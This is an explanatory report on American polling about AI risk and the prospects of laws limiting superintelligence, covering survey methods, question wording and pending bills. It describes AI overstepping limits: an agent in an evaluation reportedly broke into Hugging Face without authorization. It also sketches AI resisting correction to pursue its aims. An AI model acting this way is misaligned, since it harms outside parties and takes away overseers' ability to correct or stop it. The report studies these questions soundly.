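# Public opinion, elected officials and the political feasibility of binding limits on superintelligence

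## What is being asked, and the steps from opinion to law

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a campaign text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Some researchers, including some employees of those companies, think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. Since 2023, the debate over whether governments should restrain its development has moved from specialists' open letters into opinion polls, election campaigns and legislatures. The United States matters most because the leading developers are there. It elected a new Congress in November 2026 after a campaign in which AI was a prominent issue.

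Americans overwhelmingly want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and 64% said in an AP-NORC poll in September that AI was developing too fast. Yet in early December 2026 no federal statute placed safety duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms had "yet to become law" in late November, according to a summary of Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the emerging rules.

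Federal policy rests on voluntary commitments. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration has kept the testing framework confidential and that companies need not say whether they took part. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as "not a new AI law". The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

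These companies still face some binding rules. On 12 June (the date given in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), the Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company cut off its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, took the episode as a sign that the country lacked a consistent regulatory framework. Washington could stop a model, but it did so with a trade power and without a public safety standard that the company could have met in advance. Several states have also passed their own laws.

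### Three terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary enough to change what a poll answer or a speech means. The Future of Life Institute uses the word for systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". AP's reporters use it for models that exceed human-level intelligence, which is a lower bar. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the order tells the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents. This third usage includes even simple AI systems such as spam filters. The order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days.

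Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, where a person directs an AI to do harm, and from an ordinary malfunction that an engineer can end by switching the system off.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so anyone drafting a law has to use measurable criteria instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), sets two tests. The computing for training must cost more than $100 million, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A powerful model that its developer keeps in-house would not meet the second test.

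### Why some researchers speak of extinction

The argument is that developers cannot fully specify or inspect the aims a system ends up with, because they train it on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Continuing to run and gaining more resources would help a system achieve almost any aim, so one with the wrong aims would tend to resist correction. If it were better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, it might succeed. People could then die as a side effect of whatever it was pursuing.

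Each link in that chain is open to dispute. Nobody has observed the last one, and Tam's survey describes the likelihood and timing of the gravest risks as uncertain. Some people in the industry do share the worry. CBS News reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that a colleague who stayed agreed with him.

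Two public statements made the argument a political one. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it, which was easy to do because it proposed no particular law.

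The second statement, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, was more demanding because it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute also released a poll at around that time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

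The full wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would judge whether they had been met. A statute would have to, and that choice would largely determine how strict the ban was. Under the second condition, public opinion would help determine both whether the law was passed and when it ended.

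### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, whereas a chatbot only answers. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The evaluation therefore instructed the agent to hack but did not authorize it to attack an outside company.

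A breach of this kind is not in itself loss of control as defined above, which requires that people can no longer stop the system. But it gave politicians a concrete event to cite. By December, an AP story about Congress stated as background that frontier models had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it applies to incidents outside structured testing and to systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

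### The range of limits

"Regulating AI" can mean anything from disclosure rules to a prohibition. Disclosure rules, the mildest form, require a developer to publish how it handles severe risks and to report serious incidents, but otherwise let it build what it likes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, works this way, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

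Mandatory standards and audits go further by requiring developers to take specified measures or submit to outside checks. Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. The most demanding proposal of this type in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government standards.

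Licensing and emergency stop orders let officials block or halt particular models. Licensing requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would. Stop orders apply after an incident. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

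A pause is a temporary legal halt to developing more capable AI until stated conditions are met. AP reported that a group called Irreplaceable had just begun a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good law. The SAFE draft contains a milder measure, which would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, cap how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The draft would also let CAISI require human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think the two powers together would in effect allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. Such research is the route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement.

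The strictest proposal is a ban on developing or releasing superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban, while the one proposed in the 2025 statement could be lifted.

The ordering is rough. A ban on superintelligence forbids something that companies are still trying to build and leaves other AI alone, whereas a pause would stop work already under way in every leading laboratory. A pause could therefore cost the industry more in its first year, even though a ban sounds harsher. A single bill can also include limits from several points in the range. SAFE, for example, combines standards, a power to block releases and limits on pace. Political feasibility, meaning the chance that a limit is enacted and kept in force under existing institutions within a stated period, therefore needs a separate estimate for each limit. Three states have already enacted disclosure rules,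 but that is very weak evidence about the prospects of a national ban. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even a quick vote would leave most of 2027 and part of 2028 uncovered.

### The steps between a wish and a law

In the ordinary course a public wish has to get through eight steps before it constrains anyone.

1. People must hold an opinion. Someone who had none before the pollster called may still give an answer, which researchers call a non-attitude, and it may vanish at the first counter-argument.
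2. The opinion must attach to a particular limit. The 64% who find AI too fast could want audits, a ban or nothing from government at all.
3. It must weigh in the vote. This is salience, the importance of an issue compared with others such as prices or health care. A lawmaker can safely ignore a large majority that votes on something else.
4. Lawmakers must notice, and rank the matter high enough to spend time on it. Campaign money and lobbying press on this step and on the ones that follow.
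5. Somebody must write a bill, with definitions, a responsible agency and penalties.
6. The bill needs enough votes, first in committee and then in both chambers. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the incoming Senate, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but most bills there need 60 votes to proceed.
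7. The president must sign, or Congress must override a veto. With one party running Congress and the other the White House, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
8. An agency must enforce the law, and the law must survive in court. Much remains open even after a signature: Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with twelve co-authors a year after California passed its act, is about the choices the state still faces in carrying it out.

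A popular limit can fail even when no single step looks like a decisive obstacle, because the risk of failure accumulates across the steps. If a limit had an 80% chance of clearing each of the eight steps, given that it had cleared the earlier ones, its chance of clearing all eight would be 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The 80% is invented, and the real values surely differ from step to step and from limit to limit.

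The government can sometimes skip steps. The export order against Anthropic needed no new bill or vote. A shock can also advance several steps at once, as when bill text followed the Hugging Face breach within two days.

### How to read a poll

Most of the evidence on the first three steps comes from surveys, and their quality varies. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, for instance from a list of home addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, who usually answer online questionnaires for small rewards. The pollster then weights their answers so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and past vote. Weighting corrects only for differences the pollster measured. The remaining differences may matter more than usual in surveys about AI, since people who spend their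 spare time on online surveys could easily differ from their neighbours in how they use and regard technology.

The margin of error describes how far a result may stray by the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people who responded. Take the 64% who said "too fast" and suppose, for illustration, a simple random sample of 1,000. Then p(1 − p) is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0152, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The true share would plausibly lie between 61% and 67%.

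Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. Margins are also wider for subgroups. If 250 of the 1,000 were independents, a 64% result among them would have a margin of 6 points. A change between two polls is less certain than either result alone. With separate samples of 1,000 and results near 64%, a change of less than about 4 points could be chance. Weighting usually widens all these margins. The formula isn't strictly justified for opt-in samples, though pollsters often report a margin for them anyway. The formula also doesn't cover errors that arise because a question is leading or because some kinds of people refuse to take part, and those errors can easily exceed 3 points.

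Poll results also depend on whom the pollster counted. Surveys of all adults come closest to measuring what the country thinks. Surveys of likely voters include only people whose past voting or stated intention suggests they will turn out, and this group tends to be older and more interested in politics. Two AI polls may therefore differ because they counted different groups, even if nobody changed their mind. A senator facing re-election has more reason to care about the likely voters.

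## How worried people are about losing control of AI

In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, almost the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a researcher quit Anthropic over fears of extinction, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown.

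The comparison is slightly imperfect because the August 2025 poll covered all adults, not only registered voters, but the survey was otherwise strong. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes a probability sample of 4,446 people, surveyed from 13 to 18 August, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. In that poll, 67% also said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Many Americans were already worried in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT launched, when 61% believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

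### Why a year of incidents hardly moved the figure

The word "could" in the question probably explains much of the result. A voter who already thought in 2025 that AI might get out of control gives the same answer after a real breach, even if the breach frightened her. The share can rise only if people who had ruled out the danger, or had no view, come to think it possible.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, but with a sample of that size, a 3-point rise could easily be chance.

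Questions about harm show a large shift, but it came before the summer's breaches. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a live telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so on balance the pessimists seem to have gained more from the undecided than from the optimists. The share expecting more harm then stopped rising and was 53% in Quinnipiac University's next poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, after the Hugging Face breach.

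Concern about jobs seems a likelier cause of the earlier shift than rogue agents. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026 is consistent with this explanation. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that people who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects too, though that correlation can't show which belief came first.

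Longer-term trends depend heavily on the starting year. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. In Gallup's yearly series with Bentley University, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI*, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level. In their 2025 review of the survey literature, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

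### Speed and human control

The most detailed poll from the autumn is the AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press runs with a research centre at the University of Chicago. It surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the AP story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

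The share of people who say AI is moving "too fast" stays about the same when they can also answer "not sure". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 17 to 23 February in which 63% of US adults said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The two surveys were seven months apart, so the similar results may be partly coincidence. But they suggest that most people who choose "not sure" would otherwise have chosen one of the other two answers, and that most people who say "too fast" believe it.

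AP-NORC also asked how important it was for the US government to pursue various AI goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the centre's own summary, lists protecting workers and keeping AI under human control as the two leading goals, each at about eight in ten. *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, puts human control at 81% and competing with China at 45%. Limiting environmental harm and growing the economy each had a majority, and promoting innovation had about half.

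The 81% figure is weaker evidence of fear than it looks, because people can rate fire exits as extremely important without expecting a fire. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. The gaps between goals are more informative, because the same people rated them all on the same scale. Human control scored 36 points higher than beating China, which is President Trump's stated reason for not slowing down.

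### Possible, likely, or a daily worry

Dreksler and colleagues point out that people's thoughts about something differ from their feelings about it, and that neither translates directly into action. Surveys about extinction often mix thoughts and feelings together. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities criticized a YouGov question about how concerned people were that AI might end the human race. A person who answers "somewhat concerned" might mean that it is fairly probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought makes them anxious. The same ambiguity affects Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, in which 38% of respondents said they were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

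Other pollsters have asked more directly whether AI could destroy humanity or how likely that is. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported an early YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, on whether AI could "eventually" threaten humanity's existence. Public First, a London research firm, asked Americans in September 2026 to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) published the breakdown. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey by the magazine The Argument on whether extinction was likely. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question about extinction by specific dates.

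| What respondents said | Survey | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | YouGov, 18–21 July 2023, in Axios | 1,001 voters | about 75% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Public First, 13–15 September 2026, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults | 63% |
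| A significant risk, or almost certain | Public First, same poll | 2,064 adults | 37% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | 27% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | 9% |

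The share falls from three-quarters to under a tenth as the question wording gets stronger. Differences in dates and samples explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it, since the Public First figures differ by 26 points within one poll. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses the broader measure, which includes everyone who picked "moderate risk". The figure is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 63% expect the end of humanity.

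The time frame in the question matters just as much. In a 2023 YouGov survey that gave no time limit, 44% called human extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities, checking that result, asked about the next 50 years and got half that share. The comparison is loose because Rethink Priorities used a different scale and drew its sample from Prolific, an online pool of volunteers. Still, people who expect AI to cause extinction only in the distant future have little reason to want a law now.

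Everyday worry about AI was lower still. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The same respondents backed federal regulation by a wide margin. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were the most likely to worry, and that expectation predicted worry better than a belief that AI would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that this is because losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction.

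Attention to AI has grown since then, and the later polls closest to this question each measure something slightly different. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% were "extremely or very" worried, but the pollster had just raised the subject. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, published in July 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, found that about four in ten voters said AI made them feel worried, a share that had fallen over three years. That fall is hard to reconcile with the rise in Fox's polling. Perhaps fewer people feel worried but those who do feel it more strongly, though the two questions differ enough that the results may not conflict.

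The Argument's survey shows most clearly that people can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without ranking it as a top issue. Of the voters surveyed, 27% thought extinction likely, but 25% thought so without naming AI as one of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. This is barely more than the 6% of all voters who named AI, though rounding makes the estimate rough. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see the effects in their own lives. Some of the 27% may also have had no real opinion about extinction, since a voter who truly expected it would presumably name AI as a top issue.

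### Loss of control against other worries

When people have to choose, most worry more about other AI risks than about loss of control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The CBS News survey from the same month, which did not force a choice, found that majorities worried about both, though more people worried about misuse. In the Foundation for American Innovation's research, voters leaned towards seeing economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control.

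When people rate each worry separately, loss of control scores close to the others. The August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll allows a rough comparison. Ipsos reported that 71% were worried about permanent job losses and 67% about uncontrollable consequences. AllMind AI's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, a machine-written summary of the Reuters story and so a weaker source, gives 77% for political chaos and 61% for AI's use of electricity.

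People worry less about jobs when the question is more personal. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% predicted fewer jobs in general, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), based on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March, found that 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. Worry is more common when the question covers the whole household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% said AI might put them or someone they live with out of work.

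People worried about energy bills can object to a specific data centre near them. Only 14% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre chose electricity costs as a reason, making it the most common choice from a list of three.

The figures for children and misinformation are less direct. Quinnipiac found that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025, and only 17% in Annenberg's survey expected it to help mental health. In Quinnipiac's survey, 28% had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated, and 42% had little or no confidence that they could spot a fake. People have already experienced these problems, unlike losing control of a superintelligence. A politician can therefore respond to public unease about AI with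 a bill on electricity prices or deepfakes, without restricting frontier development.

### Who worries more

Women worry more than men about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it, and Fox News found a similar difference in concern about how fast AI is moving. Women's concern doesn't seem to depend on expecting superintelligence. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but expected more harm from it.

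Most Democrats, independents and Republicans are concerned, but Democrats are the most likely to be very concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats, 42% of independents and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89%, 80% and 78%. The Blaze reports that 17% of voters on each side of the 2024 presidential election thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although voters on the left were more likely to see a significant risk, by 26% to 17%.

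Views on how fast AI is advancing may be starting to split by party. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In a late September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, a gap of 22 points compared with 5 in the earlier poll. Trump had meanwhile spoken out against slowing down, and some Republicans may have followed him. However, different pollsters asked the two questions, and CBS News reported in mid-September that views of AI did not closely follow party or age. If the gap is real and keeps growing, the claim that worry about AI is bipartisan will need to be narrower.

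Surveys disagree about whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). But in a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,005 registered voters on 23–26 January, those over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. Younger adults were also slightly more content with the pace in the Economist/YouGov poll. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Gen Z respondents (born 1997 to 2008) expected job losses, the most of any generation, whereas a CBS News poll in May 2026 found younger people less likely than older people to expect them.

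Some of this is noise, since a sample of 1,000 voters might include only 150 people under 30. The questions also differ. Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, and young people use it most. In the same poll, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them.

Young people may also have gone from being less worried about AI than older people to being more worried. In Fox News polls, worry rose by 13 points among voters under 30 in the two years to December 2025, nearly double the rise among voters overall. Gallup's series also shows attitudes worsening most among the young. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with fieldwork in June and July, found younger adults more negative than older ones about AI's impact. But Quinnipiac's March poll found little difference between generations, with between 78% and 82% concerned in all but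 the oldest.

Familiarity with AI is associated with both optimism and concern. Annenberg found that lighter users were more negative about AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that the heaviest users of AI tools were the most optimistic. But in Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited. Dreksler and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in earlier surveys. People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it overall but can still be more worried about particular risks. Quinnipiac relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and only 14% of its sample, or about 200 people, said they knew a great deal.

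## Which limits people support, and how the wording changes the answer

Most Americans support legal limits on advanced AI, and mandatory safety standards are the most popular kind. Support for a ban has ranged from 18% to 68% in polls since the autumn of 2025, and most of the difference seems to come from what the pollster meant by a ban and which alternative people could choose.

### Three polls on the most powerful systems

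The research firm Bryson Gillette polled adults for the Future of Life Institute, which published the results three days before its statement calling for a prohibition. The figures come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute reported its own June 2026 poll in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

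In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a regulator sets safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Common Dreams reported the poll results.

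| Poll | Sample | AI in question | Limit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults, by text message and online panel | Superhuman AI, which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" | No development until proven safe and controllable, or no development ever | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, same poll | Same | Advanced AI | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% |
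| Future of Life Institute, same poll | Same | Advanced AI | Immediate pause until proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in online panels | Systems "smarter than humans" | No building until companies can demonstrate control | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, same poll | Same | Systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" | Illegal "for the time being", until research proves them safe | 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative |
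| Data for Progress, Sept 2026, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Superintelligent programs that surpass human cognition and resist shutdown | Permanent ban, plus a temporary pause on advanced AI | 68% |

These limits cover very different ranges of AI systems. A system "more powerful than those currently in existence" could be a slightly better chatbot released next month, whereas superhuman AI as Bryson Gillette defines it may be years away.

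The 64% who oppose developing superhuman AI under current conditions differ on whether a ban should be permanent. Given the option of a conditional ban, 30% of all respondents said superhuman AI should never exist, and about 34% would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

Data for Progress found 68% support for a permanent ban, but its question combined the ban and the pause, so anyone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. Common Dreams didn't print the question, so it's unclear whether respondents heard any argument against the bill.

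Bryson Gillette also had people rate several approaches one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, so at least 37% of people must have supported both, although a country can't do both at once. Many of them probably wanted firm action and would have accepted either.

### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between three approaches, two at a time, with "not sure" as an option. "No regulation" meant that AI producers would face no additional rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" meant that companies would have to put safety and security measures in their most advanced models, including measures against bioweapons and against models evading human control. The "ban" was the temporary ban in the table above.

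| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Not sure (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards against no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 | 14% |
| Standards against a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 | 13% |
| Ban against no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 | 19% |

Mandatory standards are therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others head to head. Such a winner doesn't always exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Here, majorities prefer standards to a ban, and either one to no regulation.

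If the same people answered all three questions, at least 44% preferred standards to both alternatives (78 + 66 − 100), and at most 21% ranked the ban first. But 63% chose the ban over no regulation, so at least 42% chose it in that comparison but not when the alternative was standards. An advocate could honestly report that 63% of voters support a ban, and an opponent that 21% do, using answers from the same respondents.

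The ban is worded almost identically in the two questions, according to the full questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). One version requires proof that "these systems" would be safe, and the other requires proof that "these more powerful models" would be. The ban is also option B in one question and option A in the other. Neither difference seems likely to explain the 42-point gap in support.

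This ban is really a pause, although the institute's charts call it "outright".

A harsher ban did much worse in a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank. According to a reprinted news story in The Greek Courier (2026), people preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%. That is close to the AI Policy Institute's result. But when the alternative was unregulated development, 30% chose the ban and 34% chose no regulation. The ban covered research in general and apparently had no end date, which may explain why it got less than half the support of the temporary ban.

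For a politician, the most relevant alternative to a ban is whatever would happen if the bill failed. Congress has passed no law imposing safety duties on frontier developers, so a ban may look better to voters today than it would in a country with strict standards. A ban would lose much of its appeal if a credible standards bill reached the floor at the same time.

The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern for data centres. When people had to choose between local data centres without AI rules and no new data centres, 57% chose to keep them out and 21% to let them in. When the data centres' AI systems would be subject to guardrails, a narrow plurality of 47% accepted them and 38% wanted to keep them out. Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, perhaps because a data centre causes local problems that AI safety rules wouldn't solve.

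### How precise these figures are

The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. The formula for a simple random sample of 1,007 gives 3.1 at most, since the margin is widest when p is 0.5. Rearranging the formula shows how large a simple random sample would have a margin of 4.2:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.042² ≈ 545

The poll has about as much chance error as a poll of 545 randomly chosen people. That number is smaller than the actual sample because the institute weighted the responses. If a sample has too few people of some kind, each of them has to count for more, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals. The institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

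The institute's survey has a design effect (the ratio of actual to effective sample size) of about 1.85. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported 1.67 for its summer survey of 1,320 adults, so the institute's figure is somewhat high but not unusual.

None of this puts the order of the three options in doubt, because the leads are 45 points or more. It matters more for comparisons between parties. The poll had about 339 Republicans, and if weighting reduced the effective sample size by the same proportion among them as in the full sample, theirs was about 183. The margin of error would then be about 7 points for Republicans alone and about 10 points for a gap between the parties.

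That is too wide for most of the small partisan differences in the poll to mean much. The gap on a ban is large enough, though. Both parties favour standards about equally, but 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation. The institute's report overlooks this 17-point gap and calls an 11-point difference on export controls the widest partisan gap in the study.

### Answers from people without opinions

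Few people had thought about licensing AI models before a pollster raised it, and some of their answers don't reflect real opinions. To identify such answers on another issue, Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, asked New Yorkers whether they favoured more bicycle lanes, then how upset they would be if the city did the opposite of what they wanted. He counted anyone who wouldn't be upset as having no real opinion. By that measure, most people had no real opinion, and the rest split about evenly. Two polls at about the same time, without the follow-up question, had shown overwhelming support and only 6–7% with no view.

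The AI Policy Institute didn't ask a follow-up like Moore's, so its poll doesn't show how many of the 78% who supported standards would mind if Congress did nothing. When asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 19% answered "not sure," which gives a minimum for the share without a settled view. In Searchlight's version, 36% chose neither, which suggests that many people had no settled view on the extremes.

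Some polls don't offer an "undecided" option, or almost nobody chooses it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters wanted careful development and 2 in 10 wanted rapid development, with nobody recorded as undecided. Any voters who were unsure presumably split between the two answers.

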